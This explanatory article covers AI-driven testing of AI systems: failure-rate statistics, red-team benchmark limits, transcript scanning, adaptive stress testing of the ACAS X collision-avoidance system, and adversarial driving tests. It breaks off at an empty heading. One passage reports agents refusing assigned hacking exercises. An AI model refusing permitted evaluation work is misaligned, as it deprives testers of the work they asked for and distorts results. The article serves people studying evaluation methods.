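# Using AI to test AI systems: generated scenarios, anomaly detection and adaptive tests

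## What AI does in testing, and why people use it

Testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means putting it into situations, watching what it does and deciding whether that was right. People used to do nearly all of this with simple scripts, but AI systems now do a good share of it. They invent situations, look for the ones in which another system fails, read test records and pick the next test. Engineers use them to test aircraft warning systems, driverless cars and language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and software agents.

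The purpose of this testing is assurance, which means producing evidence, good enough to act on, that a system behaves as required. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a system assured when people have good reason to believe that it will not do certain harmful things, or will do them only very rarely, say no more than once in a million demands.

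The example throughout is a driverless car approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian at the kerb. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, tested a rule-based driving program in a similar situation. The driving program is the system under test, the AI system whose behaviour the testers are examining. The scenario is the described or simulated situation in which it must act, including the width of the street, the speed of the car, the light, and the moment the pedestrian steps off the kerb. The oracle is the means of judging whether the car behaved correctly. It may be a rule (no contact, and never closer than one metre), a person watching a replay, or another model.

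An oracle can be wrong, so testers also need ground truth, which is the correct answer about a case, obtained independently of the tool they are checking. Ground truth about a collision is easy to get because a simulator stores the exact positions of the car and the pedestrian. It is harder to establish whether a swerve was reckless, and the best available ground truth for that is usually the considered judgement of human experts.

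Testers mostly treat the driving program as a black box, controlling its inputs and observing its outputs without relying on knowledge of how it works inside. Corso, Moss and colleagues give the practical reasons in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Such systems are often too complex for mathematical proof, and testing an unfinished one on a real street can be too dangerous. That leaves simulation, which can run many crossings but may still run too few.

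### Failures too rare to meet by chance

Suppose the car goes through 1,000 simulated crossings, drawn at random, and hits nobody. Its failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. For 1,000 crossings without a failure, the bound is 0.003, or three failures per thousand crossings. A car that failed at that rate and met twenty such crossings a day would fail about once every seventeen days, and the test result cannot rule out such a car.

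The rule of three is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for samples above 30 to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of operations. The rule is a slightly cautious shortcut. It gives limits of 0.150 for none in 20 and 0.056 for none in 54, while the exact limits in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, are 0.139 and 0.054.

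The calculation assumes that the tests are independent of one another and that they resemble real use. If every simulated pedestrian is an adult walking steadily in daylight, the bound holds only for such pedestrians. Tests can't be expected to resemble real use fully. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data.

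By the same rule, supporting a claim that the failure rate is below p takes about 3/p tests with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to safety tests of language models, where a test is a prompt and a failure is a harmful answer. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, an evaluator needs to test 299 prompts to keep the chance of wrongly passing it below 5%. AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts, is large enough for that but far too small for rarer harms. A clean run of 520 prompts is 77% as probable from a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts as from one that does so once in 2,000, so it hardly helps to tell them apart. Kaur concludes that a clean benchmark result is real evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones, which seems right.

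Rare failures matter when a model is used on a large scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, a query that it refuses once has a small probability of drawing a harmful answer another time. The researchers estimated that probability for every query in a small set, then extrapolated from the ten highest values to the worst query in a much larger set. A language model wrote the queries, 100,000 for each dangerous substance. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is useful, but the method assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, and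 it fits a curve to only ten values.

The other remedy is to search for failures instead of drawing tests at random. Kaur's arithmetic also shows when this helps. In an invented example, a search elicits harm nine times in ten from a model with an elevated risk and one time in ten from an acceptable model. One failed search is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-a-thousand rate. If the search succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, a failed search would be no evidence at all. The evidence therefore depends on the gap between the two rates, and a high success rate alone doesn't make a search useful. Testers can't measure that gap on the system under test, so they need other systems that they already know to be acceptable or risky.

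### Records too long to read

The second pressure comes mainly from agents, systems in which a language model works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each attempt leaves a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and any visible reasoning. Its length is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. In English, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) say some evaluation runs reach 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task, and they consider manual review infeasible at that scale.

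Shorter tests would underestimate what models can do. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, models solved about 8% of cybersecurity tasks only after testers raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The share may differ for other kinds of tasks.

*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write it up as a paper. The agent delegated tasks to helper agents, called sub-agents, 79 times, and this delegated work produced 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read the transcript. Reading only the finished paper is much quicker, but the paper can leave out much of how the agent produced it. Pilditch and colleagues used models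 to label the phases of the run and found mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses.

### Generating, detecting and adapting

AI does three different jobs in response to these pressures, and a single tool may do more than one of them.

AI can generate test scenarios. *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation* (Freeman, Robert and Wojton, 2025) describes models that read a system's specifications and code and write test cases, including unusual ones, faster than older methods do. For a crosswalk test, a generator might produce a child running out between parked cars, or low sun behind a cyclist. For a chatbot, an auditor model can play the user and improvise its side of the conversation.

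Generated scenarios can be unrealistic. If a simulated pedestrian crosses the road at fifteen metres a second, faster than any sprinter, the self-driving car being tested may well hit them, but that collision is no reason to change the car. Missing scenarios are harder to notice. If a generator has never produced a person in a wheelchair rolling backwards off the kerb, nothing in its output shows that this case is missing.

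Detecting means reading the records and flagging what looks wrong. At the crosswalk, a simple detector might flag every run in which the car braked hard. It would raise a false alarm when the car rightly brakes hard for a dog, and miss a run in which the car passes just behind a pedestrian without braking. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) report similar misses with language models in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Agents were doing unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking exercises, and some turned out to be refusing the work. A scanner (an automated reader of transcripts) that searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals, but reading by hand turned up clear refusals that contained none of those phrases.

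A detector's sensitivity is the share of real problems that it flags, and its specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it leaves unflagged. *Diagnostic tests 1* (Altman and Bland, 1994) illustrates both with liver scans, using biopsy, surgery or post-mortem examination as the ground truth.

| | Liver abnormal (258 patients) | Liver normal (86 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan flags a problem | 231 | 32 (false alarms) |
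| Scan flags nothing | 27 (missed) | 54 |
| Proportion correct | Sensitivity: 231/258 = 0.90 | Specificity: 54/86 = 0.63 |

The chance that a flagged case is a real problem depends on how common problems are, as well as on these two proportions. If a detector with those proportions checks 10,000 crossings, ten of which are real failures, it will flag nine of the ten along with about 3,700 harmless runs. A person checking the flags will therefore find about one failure in every 400. Because the detector can also miss failures, a clean report may mean only that it overlooked something, and testers using the rule of three need more tests to compensate.

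Many detectors are now language models themselves, and one that scores records against written criteria is called a judge model. Pilditch and colleagues warn against trusting a label just because several judge models agree on it. Agreement is a sign that the label is stable, but only a comparison with ground truth can establish that it is correct.

Adaptive testing uses earlier results to choose the next test. If the car came closest to the pedestrian at dusk, the next scenarios should probably be at dusk too. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists three goals for such a search: to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate the probability of failure. The search is difficult because there are so many possibilities. A pedestrian who can do one of ten things at each of fifty moments has 10⁵⁰ possible ways to cross.

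Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, is one way to cut this down. It requires framing the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions x, a rule P(s′ | s, x) for the probability of each next state, and a reward r(s, x). In the crosswalk test, the learner is the tester, and the car is part of the environment. The state holds the positions and speeds of the car and pedestrian, and an action is a disturbance, either the pedestrian's next step or an error in a sensor reading. The reward rises as the gap between car and pedestrian closes, and the designers may subtract something for unlikely disturbances. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the learner can choose each disturbance from the current state without searching over whole crossings. If the car's software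 stores information from earlier moments, the state must include it for this assumption to hold. Over many simulated crossings, the program improves its policy, a rule for choosing disturbances, to raise its expected total reward.

Adaptive testing selects a biased sample. If 400 of 1,000 adaptively chosen crossings end in a collision, the car's failure rate on the street is not 40%, because the search favored conditions likely to cause collisions. Correcting the figure requires a reweighting method called importance sampling. If the search finds no failures, the rule of three does not apply, because the tests were neither independent nor typical. The search may also have concentrated on dusk early and never tried rain. Stanford AI Lab left open the question of how much reassurance a search that finds no failures should give.

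### Why testing alone cannot give very high confidence

Some systems have to be so safe that no practical amount of testing can show they are safe enough, whether people or AI run the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of commercial aircraft, which must not suffer a catastrophic failure during the whole operational life of a type, some 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights. At about 90 minutes a flight, that means a failure rate no worse than about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. One way to derive this is to treat each hour as a trial and every failure rate as equally likely beforehand, which gives a chance of (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or close to a half. Evidence for a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take around a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years.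 With a thousand copies running side by side, it would still take over a century.

Cars are not much easier to test. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate of fatal accidents at a little over 10 per billion miles. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal accident just to support the claim that its rate is no worse.

A fast simulator can cover many miles, but the tests must also reflect real use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that demonstrating even a modest target, such as one failure in a thousand, requires testers to sample at random from an accurate profile of real use, in an environment that reproduces the real one, with a correct oracle. However many street crossings are simulated, they are useful as evidence only to the extent that the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones.

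Aircraft do get certified, and their record is good, because the argument's assumption that "nobody knows anything else" doesn't hold for them. Engineers examine the design until they have strong grounds to think that it contains few faults or none. If they are 95% confident of that, then after n hours without failure they can predict about 10n more. Ten thousand hours of failure-free testing can therefore cover the first hundred thousand hours in service, and experience in service helps to cover the hours after that.

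Bloomfield and Rushby do not think this route works for machine learning, because a trained system gets its behaviour from examples and its inner workings are too opaque to examine that way. They prefer to place little trust in the AI component and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can understand. Others hope to assure the component itself through careful training and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches have merit, and often one needs the other. For example, an emergency brake can serve as a simple guard, but if it has to recognise pedestrians, it will probably need machine learning too.

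## Searching for likely collisions in an aircraft warning system

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when another one is about to come too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X to replace the long-standing system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) describes how a learning program was used on prototypes of ACAS X to search for the most likely ways aircraft could still nearly collide. The method dates from 2015.

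### What kind of system ACAS X is

ACAS X usually issues its first instruction, such as to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. It can later strengthen the instruction to 2,500 feet a minute, or reverse it. The systems on different aircraft exchange messages so that two aircraft do not both climb or both descend.

Engineers wrote TCAS as a set of rules, but for ACAS X they wrote a mathematical model of how encounters unfold, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for an alert. A computer worked out in advance which instruction has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, and the aircraft carries the results as a large table of numbers. This is AI in an older sense of the term, automated planning under uncertainty. The version that Lee and colleagues tested has no neural network and does not learn from examples or from its own flights,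 although the AI system they used to test it does learn.

Some risk remains whatever values engineers put in the table. Pilots take time to react, and a system that warned early enough to allow for every surprise would give too many needless alerts to be usable.

### How the search works

The tester works on a simulated encounter between two aircraft, each with its own sensors, pilot and copy of ACAS X. The starting positions and speeds stay fixed during a search. They come from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory built from radar records of the whole US airspace. The simulation advances one second at a time for up to 50 steps.

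At each step the tester picks a disturbance, which here is the pilots' choice of speed, turn and climb. A simulated pilot obeys the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three, and from then on the tester controls only speed and turns. The sensors have no noise, so the search cannot find failures that start with a bad reading.

In the terms of a Markov decision process, the state s is the whole condition of the simulator and the disturbance x is the tester's action. The radar model supplies p(x | s), the probability of that disturbance in that state. The tester's reward is:

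- log p(x | s) at every ordinary step
- a fixed bonus, zero or more, if the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest.

The logarithms make the search favour likely failures. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Adding up log p(x | s) therefore gives the logarithm of the path's probability, so the failing path with the highest total is the most probable one. The penalty d guides the tester before it has found any failure, because a miss by 300 feet scores better than a miss by 3,000 feet.

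This invented example compares three paths through an encounter with only three steps and a bonus of zero. In the first, the two aircraft drift together through a few mildly unusual turns. In the second, they fly normally until one suddenly dives at the other. In the third, they pass 800 feet apart.

| Path | Probability of each step | Probability of the path | Sum of logarithms | Penalty | Total reward |
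|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift, near-collision | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.01 | −4.6 | 0 | −4.6 |
| Sudden dive, near-collision | 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 0.00081 | −7.1 | 0 | −7.1 |
| Safe pass | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.73 | −0.3 | −800 | −800.3 |

The slow drift ranks first, although the dive looks more dramatic and consists mostly of ordinary flying. This order depends on a large penalty for the safe pass. If the penalty were only 2 points, the safe pass would total −2.3, and the search would return a harmless encounter as its best result.

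None of this requires seeing inside ACAS X, which the FAA supplied as a compiled program that kept its memory hidden. The tester only needs to restart the simulator, advance it by a step, and read the probability of the disturbance, the distance and whether a near-collision has occurred. But because the memory is hidden, the tester can't see the full state from which it is choosing. Lee and colleagues therefore represented the state by a list of seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same disturbance from the same state, so replaying the list from the start restores exactly the same state, including the hidden memory.

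The tester chooses seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree in which every branch is a seed and every junction is a moment in the encounter. A simulation starts at the root and, at each junction, follows the seed with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c · √(ln N(s) / N(s, x)).

Here x is a seed, Q(s, x) is the average reward after choosing it at junction s, N(s) counts the visits to the junction, and N(s, x) counts how often the tester has tried the seed there. The second term is large for seeds seldom tried at that junction, and the constant c sets the term's weight. When the simulation reaches a junction that is not yet in the tree, the tester adds it, plays out the rest of the encounter with random seeds, and updates the averages along the path it took.

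There are far too many seeds to try them all, and a program that tried a new one at every visit to a junction would never return to a promising one. The program therefore limited the number of different seeds at a junction to roughly 0.5 · N(s)^0.85, where N(s) is the number of visits, or about 25 seeds after 100 visits. It ran 2,000 simulations for each two-aircraft encounter and saved the best path it found as a list of seeds that engineers could replay.

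### What the search found

| Search | Starting situations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | Near-collisions in 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | Near-collisions in 25 |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 near-collisions, from 10 situations |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 near-collisions, from 22 situations |

Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with plain random simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found near-collisions in a larger share of the encounters as the time limit increased. Random simulation found none, even at the longest limit of about 2,500 seconds.

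The researchers sorted the near-collisions by hand. Several came from bad timing. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the climb began below the other aircraft and led towards it. The system reversed the instruction too late. In others, a pilot first flew against the instruction and then obeyed it, though ACAS X resolved most cases of that kind. A near-collision usually required several things to go wrong together.

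Perhaps the most useful discovery came from the three-aircraft encounters. Coordination messages pass between pairs of aircraft, and an aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they go around it. The search found encounters in which all three aircraft got conflicting messages. ACAS X then directed all three to fly at the same vertical rate, and they closed on each other without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and they and the TCAS team were working on it. The discovery therefore also served as a check on the method, because the search had independently found a fault that experts considered real.

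The last two rows of the table come from a differential version of the method, which looks for failures that one system has and another lacks. It runs two simulators with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other the baseline. The reward for the first simulator is as before, but for the second the signs of the final terms are reversed, so the tester loses the bonus if the baseline has a near-collision and gains d if it does not. The reward also includes the log-probabilities from both simulators. While the two systems behave alike, the pilots in both simulators do the same things. Once the systems issue different instructions, the situations diverge and the same seed may produce different manoeuvres, so a difference in outcome can be partly due to the pilots.

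The differential searches exposed a trade-off in ACAS X. It alerts later than TCAS, which cuts needless alerts but can be too late when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. In one such encounter, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 80 feet a second, and only TCAS alerted early enough. ACAS X did better in other encounters, where TCAS issued an instruction just as the aircraft crossed in altitude and then reversed it. In one of these, the reversal and the pilots' delays in responding led the aircraft to cross three times and nearly collide on the third, while ACAS X gave one slightly earlier instruction and kept to it.

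Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that the search turned up 39% more near-collisions for TCAS than for ACAS X, a result that agrees with studies based on random simulation. It is probably better to compare the number of starting situations, because the program could return up to ten paths from each, and those paths may not be independent. Even then, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in twenty if the two systems were equally easy to break. The random simulations are stronger evidence that ACAS X is safer.

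The team reported its findings to the developers, and the findings formed part of the certification case for ACAS X. RTCA, a US body that sets aviation standards, accepted the system in September 2018.

### A found failure is not a failure rate

As with any adaptively chosen tests, the 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters are not a failure rate. In nearly six million simulated encounters drawn from the same radar-based model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS. The search's figure is about a thousand times higher. The other 82 encounters don't prove the system is safe either, since the program may have missed a possible near-collision.

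Lee and colleagues also give a probability density for each path. The altitude-crossing case above has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the radar model. A density can help rank paths, but it is not the chance that the event will happen on a given flight.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that finding the most likely failure at least gives an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. That limit applies to each path individually, but not to their combined probability. Suppose the invented encounter also had 500 other failing paths, each with probability 0.0004. The search would still return the slow drift, at 0.01, even though the other paths would add up to 0.2, twenty times as much. Estimating the total probability of failure requires other methods.

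The limit also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure. Koren and his co-authors acknowledge that the search can settle on a path that is only better than similar paths, and that it needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. The simulator in the aircraft study fell short on the second point because it left out the earlier alert that real pilots get about nearby traffic. Some of the study's near-collisions involved a pilot in level flight who suddenly climbed or dived towards a passing aircraft, a blunder that the alert makes rarer.

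### Unavoidable and repeated failures

No system could have resolved those sudden manoeuvres in the time left. This points to another weakness, which is that the reward doesn't depend on whether the system under test could have done better. If the easiest way to produce a collision is for someone else to cause it, the search will return that collision.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to driverless cars. They tested a simple driving program at a crosswalk, with the tester controlling the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. They replaced tree search with a neural network that learned which disturbances to choose. The network found collisions that were more likely than those found by tree search, and it used fewer simulation steps. Many of the collisions resulted from a real defect in the driving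 program, which ignored pedestrians until they were in the road.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, then tried a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. They set the search to find 25 failures, and in all 25, the leading car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian moved too close to it. An engineer could learn almost nothing from these failures. The reward also causes this repetition, because small variations on the best path score nearly as well as the path itself.

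They proposed a change to the reward for each problem. To deal with unavoidable collisions, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everybody followed them. The rules define a safe gap along the road and another across it. With the settings in the experiment, a car moving at speed v needs a gap of v²/(2b) to someone who is not moving along the road, where b is the car's braking deceleration. At 11 metres a second and braking at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, the gap is about nine metres. When both gaps are too small, the car must respond as the rules require, and any step at which it doesn't counts as improper. The new reward treats a collision as a failure only if the share of improper steps is above a threshold. If the run ends without such a failure, the penalty now depends on that share instead of distance.

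In a test with one pedestrian, the original reward mostly produced collisions in which the car was not at fault. With the new reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car drove improperly for more than a quarter of the time. In one example, sensor noise caused the car not to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

Corso and colleagues added a bonus for novelty to reduce repetition. The program divides each route into the same number of segments, averages the position within each segment, and uses these averages to calculate the average distance between two routes. A new failure gets a larger bonus the further its route is from those of the failures already found. In the scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, the results were more varied with the bonus than without it for the same number of search iterations.

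| Kind of failure | Original reward | With novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

Ten useful failures are much better than none, but pedestrians still caused most of them. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work. The fault rule needs to be chosen carefully, because a lenient one would hide collisions that engineers should see. The researchers assumed, for instance, that the car reacts instantly, and warned that such settings affect which failures the search finds.

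### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has kept the basic search but tried to find more varied and relevant failures. *Dynasto* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial driver to provoke failures in a driving system. It then replays the manoeuvres that caused failures from different starting positions, which uncovers failures that the training missed. This addresses a limit of the aircraft study, where each search kept the same starting position throughout. *Dynasto* also turns each failure into a sequence of events, such as one car cutting in and another braking, and links similar sequences so that engineers can examine kinds of failure instead of hundreds of separate crashes.

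*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes the same shift across the field, from finding any failure to finding diverse and meaningful ones. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the original method to systems at sea, where the disturbances can include weather and sensor noise.

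The method's developers have also written a textbook, *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), due out on 10 November. It covers ways of checking safety-critical systems, from simulation to mathematical analysis of every state a system can reach. A free version was already in use when a talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, applied some of the book's algorithms to two aircraft on a collision course.

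## Estimating a driverless car's crash rate with trained adversaries

Adaptive stress testing can show engineers how a car might crash, but a regulator also needs to know how often it will. Corso and colleagues consider an estimate of that rate important for acceptance and certification. The estimate has to cover every way of crashing, weighted by how often each occurs, whereas a search can stop after finding one convincing crash. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that anyone who has the whole distribution of failures can also pick out examples and the most likely failure, as a search would.

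In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated background drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments in otherwise normal traffic. They then corrected the crash count for the added danger.

In the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. In natural traffic, meaning a simulation fitted to records of human driving, it crashed in 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ of drives, or about one in six million. The goal was to estimate this rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. With n drives and a crash probability p, the relative margin of error is about 1.645/√(np), so the expected number of crashes, np, has to be about 30. At this crash rate, that takes about 190 million drives.

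### Giving each crash its natural weight

The correction uses importance sampling. Here an episode x is one complete drive, consisting of the starting positions and every later manoeuvre by the background cars. Let P(x) be its probability in natural traffic, q(x) its probability in the test, and I(x) the crash indicator, which is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. After n test episodes, the estimated natural crash rate is

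(1/n) · Σ I(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio P/q is the episode's weight. The estimate is right on average because an episode occurs in the test with probability q(x) and then counts for P(x)/q(x). The q's cancel, leaving the sum of I(x) · P(x) over all episodes, which is the natural crash rate. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every crash that can happen in natural traffic. The tested car's program responds the same way in both kinds of traffic, so its probabilities cancel in the ratio, and testers can compute the weight without knowing how the program works.

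Suppose a neighbouring car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 natural drives, and the tested car crashes in half of those cases. The natural crash rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one crash in 20,000 drives. If the testers make the cut-in happen in one drive in ten, 1,000 drives will produce about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so together they count as 0.05 of a crash. Dividing that by 1,000 drives gives the natural rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

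In the real simulation, the weight is a product of ratios, one for each tenth of a second. Changing the behaviour of many cars at every step would make that product vary enormously, so Feng and colleagues let nearly all the traffic drive naturally. When a car drives naturally, the two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1.

The raw crash rate in the adversarial traffic was 3.21 × 10⁻³ per drive, about 20,000 times the natural rate, so each crash must count, on average, as about 5 × 10⁻⁵ of a natural crash. The researchers ran 3.15 million adversarial drives, which implies about 10,000 crashes, together equivalent to about half a natural crash.

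### How the background drivers learn

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this task because crashes are so rare. Feng and colleagues showed this on a simpler problem, where the only aim was to make the driverless car crash as often as possible. A neural network controlled the eight nearest cars on a three-lane highway. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of 33 actions for each of them: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. It earned 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise, and it made no progress when trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

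Dense reinforcement learning instead trains the network only on critical states. A state is uncritical if no available action changes the expected outcome, as when the nearest car is too far away to matter. Removing these states eliminated 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps. With the remaining data, the network learned to raise the crash rate.

The reason lies in how such a network learns. After each batch of episodes, the program estimates how a small change in each of the network's parameters would affect the expected reward. This estimate, the policy gradient, averages one term per step:

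(estimated value of the action) · ∇π/π,

where π is the probability that the network gave to the action and ∇π is the change in that probability as the parameters change. In an uncritical state, all actions have the same value. The probabilities of all actions must always add up to one, so an increase in one means a decrease in others, and the terms average out to zero. In any finite sample they do not cancel exactly, and the result is noise. If 993 steps in 1,000 contribute only noise, the few informative ones have little effect. Removing the uncritical steps leaves the average unchanged and, on an assumption that is reasonable early in training, cuts the variance by about 99.3%.

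Removing uncritical steps also leaves fewer steps between a crash and its causes. In one episode, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, which let another car change lanes 2.8 seconds later and cause a crash. Once the program had removed the 28 uncritical steps in between, the reward for the crash could pass directly back to the cut-in.

Nobody knows exactly which states are critical, so the researchers used a criticality measure, a deliberately high estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as the next second. The method works only if this measure identifies the critical states.

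Estimating a crash rate needs a different reward, because a network that simply maximised crashes would favour the easiest ones to cause, however rare they are in natural traffic. The aim now is an estimate that varies as little as possible from one test to another. The variance of a single weighted result is

E[I · (P/q)²] − (crash rate)²,

where E is the average over test episodes. The crash rate is fixed, so the network has to reduce the first term. For each training episode it receives the reward

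−I(x) · P(x)/q(x) · P(x)/b(x),

where b(x) is the episode's probability under the policy that collects the training data. Dividing by b corrects for the use of that policy, so the average reward is exactly minus the first term. A crash always costs points, and it costs most if it is common in natural traffic but rare in the test. The network can cut its losses by making such crashes more frequent. It controls only one number, the probability that the most threatening car makes its dangerous manoeuvre, and the criticality measure selects the car and the manoeuvre.

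Feng and colleagues collected all the training data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 0.01. They had also tried collecting it with the network's own current policy. The network then caused more and more crashes during training, but the finished test underestimated the crash rate. With this approach, training doesn't penalize the network for missing a kind of crash that its current policy never produces, so the network can improve its score by no longer producing crashes that are hard to evaluate.

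### Results in simulation and on test tracks

For the 400-metre drive on two lanes, the adversarial test reached the target precision after an average of about 91,000 drives, compared with about 190 million in natural traffic.

| Simulated drive | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with trained adversaries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 4 km, two lanes | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
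| 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Busy roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

These counts leave out the training, which ran on 500 processor cores. The researchers also put a second driving model into the 400-metre test without retraining the background drivers. The estimate was again accurate and took about a thousandth as many tests.

To check the method, they compared its estimate with the result of 2.34 × 10⁸ drives in natural traffic. At the observed rate, those drives included only about 37 crashes, so their result has its own margin of error of about 27%. The comparison would have revealed a large error, but not a bias of 10%. They also found that the estimates agreed for four types of crash, but this is weaker evidence because the same 37 crashes are divided among the types.

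The track tests used a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The car drove on a highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The other cars existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the Lincoln by radio. The estimate reached the target precision after 156 tests on the highway and 117 at Mcity, compared with more than 20 million in natural traffic.

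That is a gain of about 10⁵, much larger than in simulation, probably because the researchers used a simpler model of how people drive. With the full traffic model, even the adversarial test would have taken around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The researchers also tested only the Lincoln's decisions and control. The car received the other cars' positions directly, so it didn't have to detect them with its own sensors.

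### What "unbiased" means

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it has the same mathematical expectation as an estimate from natural traffic. But their "natural traffic" is a simulation they built from recordings of human drivers in two University of Michigan programmes. The estimate can therefore be unbiased in this sense even if the simulation matches real roads poorly.

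Any error in P(x) carries over into the weights. If real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, every crash that starts with a cut-in gets half the weight it should. If an event never occurs in the simulation, its P(x) is zero and so is its weight, however often the testers stage it. Suppose a ladder falls off a truck in one real drive in a million, and the tested car always hits it. The true crash rate would then be about seven times the estimate, and running more tests would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

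The researchers acknowledge that they focused on road layout and vehicle movements, and that adding factors such as weather would require more data. They still write that results from their simulated natural traffic can represent a car's safety in the real world, because the simulation is based entirely on driving data. That claim seems too strong, since driving data contain few crashes and may contain no example of a rare hazard.

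### Rare crashes with large weights

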